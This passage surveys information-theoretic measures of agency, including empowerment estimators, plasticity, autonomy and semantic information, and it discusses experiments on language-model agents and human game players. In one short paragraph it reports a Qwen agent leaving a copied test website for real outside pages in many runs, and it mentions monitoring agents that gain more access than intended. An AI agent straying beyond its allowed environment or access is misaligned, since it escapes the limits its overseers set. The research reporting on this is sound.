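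Their version also counts the whole series of states, not just the last one, which can by itself change empowerment a lot. On the open grid, the agent can end in any of 61 cells after five steps, but it can take 3,125 different routes to them. Its empowerment is therefore 11.61 bits instead of 5.93, even though feedback doesn't help when every action has a predictable result. The peak around the pushable box also disappears, because the agent's route already shows every action it took and the box's position adds no information.

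*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a case where feedback makes a large difference to empowerment, although Salge and colleagues had expected in 2013 that it would make little difference in most scenarios. In a grid world with random disturbances, longer fixed plans made an agent in the middle more likely to be reset. Its open-loop empowerment therefore fell as the horizon grew, and was highest in a corridor in the corner. With closed-loop policies, empowerment grew with the horizon and was highest in the middle.

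### Process empowerment and the windy bridge

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, proposed another closed-loop version, which still looks only at the final state. The agent starts in state s₀, takes actions A₀, …, A_T and observes states S₁, …, S_T along the way. Its process empowerment is

E(s₀) = max over policies of I(S_T₊₁; S₁, …, S_T, A₀, …, A_T | s₀).

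Process empowerment takes the maximum over policies that can respond to everything the agent has observed so far. An extended version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates this maximum by improving the policy for each time step in turn. When there is no noise, process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment.

Their main example is a narrow bridge, three cells long, with a small area on its left and a large open space on its right. The agent dies if it falls into the water on either side, and in the case they plot, the wind pushes it to a random neighbouring cell three times in ten. Open-loop empowerment dips in the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water. An agent that always moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest open-loop empowerment would therefore stay on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily from left to right because an agent that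 can see where the wind has blown it can correct its course. The gap between the averages of the two measures grew as the wind got stronger.

Tiomkin and colleagues also tested whether a simple controller could cope better with surprises if its moves were mixed with moves that increased the agent's empowerment. In one experiment, the controller always headed right along a hallway, where a horseshoe-shaped obstacle could trap it. Without noise, both open-loop and process empowerment got the agent around the obstacle. When the agent moved at random one time in five, only process empowerment did. In a second experiment, the controller drove around a racetrack but steered off it in a few places. With random moves one time in four, process empowerment still kept the agent on the track, but open-loop empowerment almost completely failed.

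Tiomkin and colleagues designed these small grids to bring out the difference. The results are good evidence that an agent in a dangerous, noisy place should allow for its own ability to react. The evidence that process empowerment measures control is weaker because, as Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge, the formula also counts what the agent merely observes. For example, an agent with only one possible action might watch a coin that lands at random and then stays where it is. Its first observation predicts the final state perfectly, so its process empowerment is 1 bit, even though it controls nothing and the directed information from its actions is zero.

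Something similar can happen on the bridge. If the wind blows the agent into the water early on, it stays there, so observing the fall predicts where it will end up. Some of the gap between process and open-loop empowerment may therefore come from predictability rather than control. Tiomkin and colleagues describe a version that would let the agent react but count only the effect of its actions, though they don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it.

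### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of dependence affects every measure of agency. They split the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed into four: a boundary, goals, adaptive behaviour, and being the source of one's actions. They argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

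1. To find the boundary, one has to decide what is part of the agent. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
2. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables appear in the causal model.
3. Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if it wanted the room at 20°, so we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
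4. A fixed rule that gives a different action for each input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues argue informally, and say they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a proof. The third and fourth choices matter little for empowerment, which leaves out goals and doesn't require the agent to learn, but the first two matter a great deal. Suppose Beth's lamp button works perfectly, but her hand trembles and does the opposite of what she intends one time in ten. If we count her intentions as her actions, the capacity from her actions to the lamp is 0.53 bits. If we count her hand movements instead, it is 1 bit. The first number would probably be more useful to a doctor assessing her tremor, and the second to an electrician checking the lamp.

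Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Some descriptions are wrong, such as the one in which Ann controls her window. We can show that the timer's setting isn't one of her actions by asking her to change it. Abel and colleagues also suggest we might choose between frames by how well they help us predict or explain what a system does, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

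Some conclusions also hold across many frames. Neither merging outcomes nor removing actions ever increases a channel's capacity. So if Ann has no effect on the street lamps as measured by a precise light meter, she has none as measured by a cruder one, or with fewer actions available. A score of zero with precise sensors and many actions is therefore more informative than a score of 3 bits under any description.

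### Which comparisons survive

The safest comparison is between two situations of the same agent, with the description held fixed. If Beth gets a key and nothing else changes, the key is what raises her empowerment over her location from 0 to 1 bit. The direction of a change can still depend on the horizon. When an agent moves from the corridor into the closed room, its one-step empowerment rises but its five-step empowerment falls. It makes sense to try several reasonable horizons and trust the ranking only if it stays the same.

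Scores are harder to compare if the agent's body or sensors change. Suppose a robot on the grid gets a camera that lets it see the pushable box. Its five-step score can rise from 5.93 to 7.79 bits without any change in what it can do to the world. One can find how much of the increase comes from the camera by recalculating the later score with the old sensor. Here that gives 5.93 bits again, so the whole increase comes from seeing the box.

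Comparing two agents with the same actions, sensors and horizon is almost as easy as comparing one agent at two times. This works well for identical robots, but people have only roughly the same actions and sensors, and the differences may be what we care about. Suppose two people, one of whom uses a wheelchair, are in front of a building that has stairs but no ramp. If we give both the same standard list of actions, including "climb the stairs", they get the same score. We have to use each person's own list of actions to find out that only one of them can get in.

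Empowerment is hardest to compare between agents of different kinds. The formula applies to any agent with actions and sensors, but two scores aren't comparable just because both are in bits. A heating system that can hold a room at any of 200 temperatures, and can tell them apart, scores log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, while Beth with her key scores 1 bit. Making the heating system's dial and thermometer ten times finer would add another 3.32 bits, but nobody would think that its agency had grown relative to Beth's.

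One way around this is to measure different agents by their effect on the same thing over the same time. We could ask how well a child, a dog and a robot vacuum cleaner can each control whether the kitchen door is open a minute from now. This gives up the original idea of measuring through each agent's own sensors, since the vacuum cleaner may have no sensor for doors. The three scores would be comparable, but only as measures of control over that door.

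## Estimating empowerment in large systems and testing it

To compare how much control the child, the dog and the vacuum cleaner have over the kitchen door, we would need a channel for each. In a small grid world, the researcher can write down the channel's full table of probabilities. Nobody has such a table for a real kitchen, a camera image or a web page, so researchers have to estimate empowerment from records of what agents do. Whether an estimate is likely to be too high or too low depends on the method.

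### Why exact calculation fails

The number of states can be an even bigger problem than the exponential growth in action sequences. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) estimate that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm takes roughly Nᴷ S² operations for N actions, K steps and S states. If each state is a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels, S is 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰.

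A researcher could estimate the probabilities by counting only the pictures that the agent has actually seen, but with few trials this tends to make empowerment look too high. Suppose she tests a button that isn't connected to the lamp, which comes on at random half the time. She presses the button once, leaves it alone once, and compares the results. Half the time the lamp does something different in the two trials, and she estimates 1 bit, or perfect control. Otherwise she estimates 0 bits. Her estimate averages half a bit, though the true value is zero. More trials would reduce this error, but trying each of 3,125 five-step sequences a hundred times would take 312,500 trials from every starting state.

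### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende's method avoids the table. If you can tell from an outcome what the agent did, its actions must have made a difference. Since mutual information is symmetric, we can write it as

I(A; O) = H(A) − H(A | O),

where the first term is easy to calculate because the experimenter chooses how to mix the actions. The second depends on the true probability of each action given the outcome, which nobody knows. Mohamed and Rezende train a neural network, the decoder, to estimate it from past attempts. If q(a | o) is the probability that the decoder gives to action a after outcome o, then

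I(A; O) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | o).

This is called a variational lower bound, and the two sides are equal only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. For example, take the button that works nine times in ten, and press it half the time. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits. The bound depends on how confident the decoder is that the woman pressed the button when the lamp is on, and that she didn't when it is off:

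| Decoder's confidence | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.32 |
| 99.99% | −0.33 |

The estimate falls if the decoder is either underconfident or overconfident. A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent has little control, or only that the decoder is bad. The estimate can still exceed the true value if we test the decoder on the attempts it learned from, because it may have memorised them.

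Training alternates between fitting the decoder to recent attempts and shifting the mixture of actions towards those the decoder recognises most easily. Another network learns to output the resulting value directly for any state. Because this network approximates that value, its output isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

To test the method, Mohamed and Rezende calculated exact five-step empowerment in grid worlds with at most 400 states and compared it with estimates that used only images. Both peaked in the same places, such as the middle of a cross-shaped room. In a world with two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and R², another measure of agreement, was 0.90, so the estimates probably ranked the cells correctly but were off by a constant amount or factor.

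They also tried worlds where calculating empowerment exactly was impractical. In one, a locked door separated two rooms. Estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, then highest near the door. In another, lava flowed through a maze, and an agent that always took the step with the highest expected empowerment built a wall to keep the lava out. This sensible behaviour shows only that the estimates were good enough to choose between actions.

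Comparing two places by their lower bounds on empowerment is risky. If one place has a true value of 3 bits and an estimate of 1, and another has a true value of 2 and an estimate of 1.8, the estimates rank them in the wrong order. This could easily happen if the place with more options is also more complicated, since that would make it harder to train the decoder there.

### Picking out the real outcome

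A contrastive estimator trains a network on a kind of multiple-choice question. The network receives an action and K outcomes. One of these really followed the action, and the others come from elsewhere in the records. The network gives each outcome o a score f(a, o), and training raises the score of the real one relative to the rest. The most common version, InfoNCE, uses the bound

I(A; O) ≥ average of log₂ [exp f(a, o) / mean over j of exp f(a, oⱼ)],

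where the mean runs over all K outcomes. If the network can't tell the outcomes apart, the estimate is zero. If it always picks the right one with certainty, the estimate approaches log₂ K, and it can't go any higher. With 256 outcomes to choose from, an agent with 12 bits of control would therefore appear to have at most 8. Each further bit requires twice as many outcomes.

So contrastive estimates, like the decoder's, tend to be too low. This is hard to avoid. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information requires exponentially many samples if we assume nothing about the distribution.

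### Linear channels and water-filling

Researchers can also estimate empowerment by making assumptions about the channel, as they often do for robots and other systems whose positions and forces vary continuously. Jung and colleagues point out that in a simulation of such a system without noise, every action usually leads to a slightly different state, so every state gets the maximum score. They therefore add a little random noise, which we can think of as a limit on how finely the agent can act or sense. The score depends on the amount of noise, so a figure in bits for a continuous system means little unless we know what noise the researchers assumed.

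The simplest assumption is that the outcome equals the action multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The capacity then has an exact solution, provided there is a limit on the average squared size of the actions. Suppose a toy boat moves twice as far for a push forwards as for an equal push sideways, and waves jostle it equally in both directions. In direction i, let gᵢ be the distance that a unit push moves it, σ² the variance of the waves' effect, and pᵢ the share of the pushing budget. Then

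C = Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ² pᵢ / σ²), where pᵢ = max(0, ν − σ²/gᵢ²),

and ν is whatever level uses up the whole budget. This solution is called water-filling. Picture a tank with a floor at two heights, σ²/gᵢ² for each direction, and pour in the budget as water. With σ² = 1, the floor is at 0.25 for forward pushes and at 1 for sideways pushes. One unit of water rises to a level of 1.125, so forward pushes get 0.875 of the budget and sideways pushes get 0.125. The capacity is 1.17 bits. With only half a unit, the water never reaches the higher part of the floor, so the best plan is to push only forwards, and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

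The solution is exact for a linear channel, but most real channels aren't linear, and for those it can overestimate or underestimate empowerment. If the boat is against a quay, a linear model fitted in open water still predicts that the boat can move towards the quay, and overestimates its empowerment. If a door stays shut when Beth pushes lightly and opens when she pushes hard, a linear model fitted to light pushes gives her an empowerment of zero, which is too low. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* applies the Gaussian method to images by first learning a compact description of the system, so its estimates also depend on that description.

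*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) drops the assumption of linear dynamics but keeps Gaussian distributions. Neural networks give the mean and variance of the next state for each action. The method also uses a Gaussian to approximate the overall distribution of next states, averaged over actions. For a given distribution over actions, this approximation can only raise the estimate, because the next-state distributions for individual actions differ more, on average, from a wrong overall distribution than from the true one. The method also considers only Gaussian distributions over actions, which can lower the estimate. On a simulated pendulum, the estimate was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still. An agent that only needs to find the best state can use such an estimate even if its value in bits is wrong.

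### Tests on language-model agents

Agreement with exact values shows that an estimator works. It doesn't show that empowerment tracks anything else we care about, so researchers have also compared it with how well agents perform. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner studied agents that read a text, write down an action and get another text in return. Their method, EELMA, has four steps:

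1. Take an observation, the action that followed it, and a later observation from the same run. The delay is random, and short delays are more likely than long ones.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and compress each list to 32 numbers.
3. Train one contrastive network to pick out the later observation given only the current one, and another to do so given the current observation and the action.
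4. Subtract the first network's score from the second's, and average the difference.

The result estimates effective empowerment, since it uses the actions the agent actually chose. Turning texts into numbers matters because the same state can have many descriptions. When Song and colleagues had a language model reword the observations in two games, simple counting treated each wording as a new state and made typical errors of 0.30 and 0.44 bits, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

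EELMA's estimate can be too high or too low, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound. Suppose the current observation gives 3 bits of information about the future, and the observation and action together give 3.5, so the action adds 0.5 bits. If the two estimates are too low by 0.4 and 0.1 bits, the difference comes out as 0.8 bits. If they are too low by 0.1 and 0.7, it comes out as −0.1. True mutual information can't be negative, but some of the estimates in the results are.

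The two games were Gridworld, in which the agent moves around boxes to reach a goal, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which it moves disks between three rods. Song and colleagues could calculate the true values in both by counting, and the rank correlation between these and EELMA's estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94. They also changed the agent's surroundings while keeping the language model the same. Effective empowerment was very low when fixed boxes left the agent only two squares, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when the agent could move the boxes. This is good evidence that effective empowerment depends on the agent's options.

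Other experiments changed the agent itself. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised effective empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 showed no such pattern. Adding boxes or disks lowered effective empowerment relative to the capacity. In most of these comparisons, agents with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward.

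There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* to show that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on average reward. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the states, that every state is reachable, and that the agent chooses better actions more often. It works in only one direction, so an agent with low effective empowerment, like the striker in front of an open goal, may still earn a high reward.

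However, part of the correlation may come from the experiment's design, because the agents had many different goals and EELMA's calculation leaves the goals out. Suppose an agent in a corridor is randomly told to go to the left or right end, and it first blinks a light on that side. The blink doesn't move the agent, but it predicts perfectly where the agent will end up, so EELMA counts it as a full bit of effective empowerment. As with Ann's curtains and the street lamps, an unmeasured cause, here the instruction, produces the correlation. A competent agent pursues its goal consistently, so its early actions predict where it will finish. EELMA therefore partly measures how consistently an agent pursues goals, which naturally goes with success. Checking EELMA against directly counted values can't detect this problem, because it affects those values too.

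Song and colleagues then tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all released in 2024 or early 2025. In three of the four kinds of website, the correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, but each correlation rests on only four models. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship. Over all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily be chance with so few points. Five simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were, did worse, with correlations between −0.38 and 0.16.

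The way of scoring success also matters. The reward in these comparisons is discounted, so that a task counts for less if it takes more steps. The results for the Reddit tasks were:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

Of the three models, GPT-4o has the highest discounted reward and the highest effective empowerment. o3 has the lowest effective empowerment, even though it completed more tasks than GPT-4o and more than three times as many as GPT-4o-mini.

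Effective empowerment can rise for reasons unrelated to success at the tasks. In 40% of its Reddit runs, Qwen left the copied site for outside pages such as the real Reddit, which raised its effective empowerment without helping with the tasks. In customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench, effective empowerment rose with model size for an airline but fell with it for a shop, where every model failed at least 93% of the time. The smaller models had invented many invalid commands there and received many different error messages. An agent that can choose which error message it gets does control what it observes, so this counts as empowerment under the original definition, although it isn't the kind of control anybody wanted to measure.

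The measure was more useful for finding important moments within a run. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Effective empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. The measure could help people monitor agents that gain more access than they should, since nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance. But Qwen's visits to outside websites suggest that a monitor would also raise false alarms.

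Even a perfect correlation with task performance would only partly answer the original question. A strong chess program and a weak one have the same legal moves, and so equal options, but the strong one wins more. A number that correlates with winning reflects skill in pursuing goals, which is only one of the things people call agency. It doesn't measure whether the goals are the agent's own, and here the researchers supplied them.

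### Tests on people playing games

Players of an open-ended game choose their own goals, so researchers can test whether they seek empowerment without being told to. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, up to a total of 720. A human, made from clay and life, can lead to 83 further elements, while an alien, made from space and life, leads only to a UFO.

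Brändle and colleagues used these counts as empowerment values, although they aren't channel capacities. The counts measure how promising an element is rather than what the player can do right now, since they include combinations with elements the player may not have yet. Because players don't know the full list of combinations, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate which combinations would seem likely to work and what they would produce.

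They then compared each combination that a player tried with a random one that the player could have tried. Empowerment predicted the choices with a coefficient of 0.38, which means that each unit of difference in empowerment multiplied the odds of a choice by about 1.46. The coefficient was 0.22 for a preference for rarely used elements and 1.76 for a preference for recently used ones, though the latter was so large partly because recently used elements stayed on the screen.

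Players may have seemed to seek empowerment only because they wanted combinations that worked, since a failed combination makes nothing and so can't be empowering. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful choices with other successful combinations, and failures with other failures. The coefficient for empowerment, now based on the game's real combinations, was only 0.08. A second method, which controlled for expected success, gave 0.12. Both results were statistically significant, but with over four million choices even a tiny effect would be. They suggest that players prefer empowering elements, but that much of the original effect came from wanting combinations to work.

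Players were also more likely to continue after making empowering elements, while recent successes in themselves made them slightly more likely to stop. This fits the idea that people enjoy having more to do, but also the idea that they want to discover many elements and see that some help them do so. Brändle and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including that players set themselves goals or want to learn how the game works.

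Brändle and colleagues tested whether players rely on what they know about the world by making two versions of an earlier game, both with the same combinations. One had normal names and pictures, and the other had meaningless names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.30 among the 97 people playing the normal version and −0.05 among the 98 playing the scrambled one. So people can seek empowering elements only if they can guess which ones they are. However, the experimenters paid both groups for finding new elements, so seeking empowering ones was also a way to earn money.

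*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2026) used a definition much closer to the original. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal. Players can collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. For each state a player had been in, the researchers calculated one-step empowerment from that player's own record, then added up the values. They left out moves from place to place and treated untried actions as having unpredictable results.

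Among both adults and children, players with higher total empowerment reached significantly more of the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. So did players with higher entropy in the states they visited. Information gain, which measures how much players tried that was new to them, was linked to achievements in adults but not in children. Adults had higher empowerment than every type of artificial agent in the study, though Lidayan and colleagues didn't train any agents to seek empowerment, because calculating it at that scale took too much computation.

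Players with higher totals explored more, but this doesn't show that they were trying to gain control, because the total partly measures exploration itself. A player who visits more states has more values to add up, and one who tries more actions in each state has fewer actions that count as unpredictable. An expert who goes straight to one goal might get a low total despite being able to do almost anything in the game.

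Having goals may matter as well. Some players talked to themselves, and Lidayan and colleagues counted how often they mentioned goals, such as getting meat. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often also reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.80. The sample is very small, and children who were doing well may have had more goals to talk about.

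Neither study changed how much people wanted empowerment, so neither can show that this desire causes exploration. Researchers can test this in artificial agents by adding a reward for empowerment. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents according to how much knowing their last action helped to predict their next observation. They compared these agents with others that got a reward for novelty or no extra reward, training each type ten times in each world. In a world of three connected rooms, the empowerment agents learned to reach the goal about ten times faster than those without an extra reward, but the novelty agents were faster still. In a world where a key opened a door across a corridor, the empowerment agents were the fastest, but only slightly. In a third world, they did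 no better than the agents without an extra reward. Seeking control can therefore help an agent explore, at least in some small worlds, but an agent could benefit from such a reward even if the reward were a poor measure of its control.

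## Information measures of other sides of agency

Empowerment depends only on what an agent's actions can do, so a woman who tosses a coin to decide whether to press a lamp's button has as much empowerment as one who presses it when she wants to read. Other information measures depend on how the agent behaves. Some measure how much it responds to what it observes, and others measure how well a goal explains its actions. Three simple systems illustrate the differences.

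1. A thermostat controls the heater in a hut. People keep going in and out, so at the start of each minute the hut is equally likely to be cold or comfortable. If it's cold, the thermostat turns the heater on for that minute and makes it comfortable. If it's comfortable, the thermostat leaves the heater off, since heating would make it too hot.
2. A machine tosses a fair coin every minute and presses a button if the coin lands heads. The button turns a lamp on for that minute, and otherwise the lamp is off.
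3. A prisoner is in a cell with two doors. Each minute, a guard is equally likely to be nearby or away. The prisoner waits if the guard is nearby, and tries a door if the guard is away, taking the two doors in turn. Both doors are always locked, and the guard knows this and ignores him.

The thermostat and the machine each have 1 bit of empowerment per minute, because each has two actions with different results. The prisoner has 0 bits, although he behaves more sensibly than the machine.

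### Responding to what happens

Plasticity is how much an agent's observations can influence its actions. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues measure it as the directed information from observations to actions. The earlier sections used directed information the other way, to measure the influence of actions on states.

Ordinary directed information covers two sequences of the same length, both starting at the beginning of time. That is too restrictive for a teacher who wants to know how much the lessons in week 3 influenced a pupil's answers in week 10. Abel and colleagues therefore introduce generalised directed information, which lets her choose one window for the causes and another for the effects. Write O[a:b] for the observations from step a to step b, and number the steps so that each observation comes just before the action with the same number. Then

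I(O[a:b] → A[c:d]) = Σᵢ I(O[a:min(b, i)]; Aᵢ | O[1:a−1], A[1:i−1]),

where i runs from the larger of a and c up to d. Each term measures how much the observations in the first window tell us about one action in the second, beyond what we could already predict from the observations before the first window and from all earlier actions. If the lessons come after the answers, the result is zero. It is also zero if the pupil learned a single fact in week 3 and has used it in her answers every week since, because her earlier answers already show its influence.

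The plasticity of an agent is the largest value of this quantity over some set of environments. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) compares it with empowerment, which holds the environment fixed and takes the maximum over agents. If the set contains only the agent's actual environment, plasticity is the value of the quantity in that environment. In their actual environments, the thermostat and the prisoner each have a plasticity of 1 bit per minute, because one bit of new information determines what each of them does every minute. The machine has a plasticity of 0 in every environment, because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

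Plasticity mirrors empowerment because the model defines agents and environments symmetrically. An agent is a rule that takes the history so far and produces an action, possibly at random, and an environment is a rule that takes the same history and produces an observation. Swapping the names "action" and "observation" therefore turns an agent into an environment and vice versa. This makes the influence of observations on actions both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. If Bob has more chips, he can make more different bets, which gives Alice more to respond to.

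The trade-off between plasticity and empowerment follows from a conservation law:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A).

All the information that the actions and observations share flows either from actions to observations or from observations to actions. Over T steps, they can share at most T log₂ n bits, where n is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. If the flow in one direction reaches this limit, the flow in the other must be zero. The machine reaches the limit with 1 bit of influence on its lamp, so its plasticity is 0. The thermostat reaches the same limit with 1 bit of plasticity, so its actions have no influence on its observations in this sense, even though it keeps a hut warm. As with the striker in front of an open goal, this is because the action is predictable: anyone who has seen the temperature already knows what the thermostat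 will do.

Suppose the thermostat develops a fault and, one time in ten, does the opposite of what it should. Its plasticity falls to 0.53 bits, and the directed information from its actions rises from 0 to 0.47 bits. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. If we apply this criterion to actual behaviour, the faulty thermostat is an agent and the working one isn't. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position wouldn't be an agent either.

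Using capacity for empowerment avoids this problem and gives the working thermostat 1 bit each of plasticity and empowerment. But the trade-off then disappears, because the theorem is about one particular agent in one particular environment, while capacity describes how some other agent could behave in its place. The theorem also applies only when both quantities cover the same two windows of time. Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent could alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment, as people do when they listen and then speak.

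Their example of the trade-off is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever's control over the light increases from room to room until it is complete in the rightmost one. The mouse gets the most new information from its environment on the left and has the most control over it on the right. If the mouse ignores the light, however, its plasticity is 0 in every room, including the leftmost.

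More strangely, plasticity is zero in any environment without randomness. Suppose a girl teaches herself to cook from a book. Page 40 has the same words whenever she opens it, so her observations depend only on her own actions and carry no information beyond them. Her plasticity is therefore zero, even if the book has changed everything she does. The maximum over a larger set of books is also zero, unless the set includes an environment that hands her a book at random. Abel and colleagues note the problem and suggest measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead. Even a fixed environment can look random to an agent that forgets what it has seen.

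High plasticity also does not guarantee agency in the ordinary sense. A puppet has high plasticity because it responds perfectly to its strings. A woman who weighs a friend's advice and one who obeys a swindler's every instruction get the same score if their actions depend equally on what they hear.

### Determining oneself

The puppet lacks what the first section called being the source of one's own choices. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed measuring something like this by how well a system's state predicts its next state once we know what the environment has been doing. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, gives the formula as

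Aₘ = H(Vₜ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ),

where V is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and m is how far back we look at the environment.

Ann's curtains show why the formula has to include the environment. If they are closed now, they will probably be closed in ten minutes, so their present state predicts their next one, but only because it will still be dark. If we already know that it's dark, the curtains' present state adds nothing to the prediction, and Aₘ is zero.

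This correction can go too far if the system controls its environment. Suppose a woman keeps a diary and reads yesterday's entry each morning to decide what to do. Her behaviour depends on her own past, but it does so through the diary. If we count the diary as part of the environment, Aₘ gives the diary the credit. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend leaving the environment out and using

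A* = I(Vₜ₋₁; Vₜ).

Many interesting systems both influence their environment and are influenced by it. For these systems, the two formulas disagree, and observation alone isn't enough to determine how much to attribute to the system. If we know how the parts interact, we can use a causal version, in which we set the system's state by intervention and measure the effects.

The thermostat's state is its heater setting, which the temperature completely determines, so its autonomy is 0. The machine's autonomy is also 0, because each toss is independent of the last. This seems right, since a random choice isn't the same as a choice of one's own. The prisoner's state is the door he will try next. If we know only whether the guard is away, it could be either door, but if we also know which door was next a minute ago, we can work out which is next now. His autonomy is therefore 1 bit.

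However, A* for the prisoner is 0. The guard is away half the time, and the door changes whenever he is away, so the previous door alone gives no information about the next one. Neither does the guard's position alone, but the two together determine the next door. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) calls such cases complementary or synergistic. The standard example is XOR, which has the same structure as the prisoner's rule. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. Aₘ attributes it entirely to the prisoner, but we could equally well attribute it to the guard.

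The measure also gives high scores to systems that merely keep running. Suppose a clock in a sealed box is started at a random hour, and we look only at the hour hand. Its state has log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits of entropy, nothing outside affects it, and each hour determines the next. By this measure, the clock is more than three times as autonomous as the prisoner. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, found a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and a clock is a simple kind of memory. Albantakis asks whether a memory of the environment should count towards autonomy or against it. The measure also does not distinguish Luke, whose fear keeps him indoors, from the neighbour who likes being at home. If we record only where they are, their states never change, so both have an autonomy of 0.

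*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* describes a related measure, "G-autonomy", which is how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future, compared with predictions from the past of its surroundings alone. It is easier to use with real data because it relies on standard regression methods instead of a full table of probabilities, but a clock would also score high on it.

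### Information a system needs in order to persist

An animal, unlike a clock, has to use information to stay alive. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to maintain its own existence. The paper's test is to scramble the system's information about its environment and see whether the system survives as well as before.

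For example, some birds hide food and remember where. If we moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would no longer match its surroundings, and it would be more likely to starve within a year. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would crumble no faster. A hurricane depends on a flow of energy from warm sea to cold air, but if we moved it to a different warm sea, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. Unlike the birds, rocks and hurricanes don't need information about their surroundings to persist.

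To put a number on this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose a viability function V, which measures how well the system is persisting at some later time. They then merge states of the environment, so that the system can no longer distinguish them, and look for the merging that destroys the most information without changing viability. The amount of stored semantic information is what remains:

S = min over φ of I(X₀; φ(Y₀)), subject to the same final V.

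Here X₀ and Y₀ are the initial states of the system and the environment, and φ is the rule for merging. A second version, observed semantic information, covers what a system learns over time, as when a bacterium senses where food is and swims towards it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculated the stored version for a simulated agent in a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle cell and knows which cell contains food, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can eat food in any of the three middle cells at once, so it only needs to know whether the food is far left, near or far right. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. This is the agent's semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits don't affect its survival.

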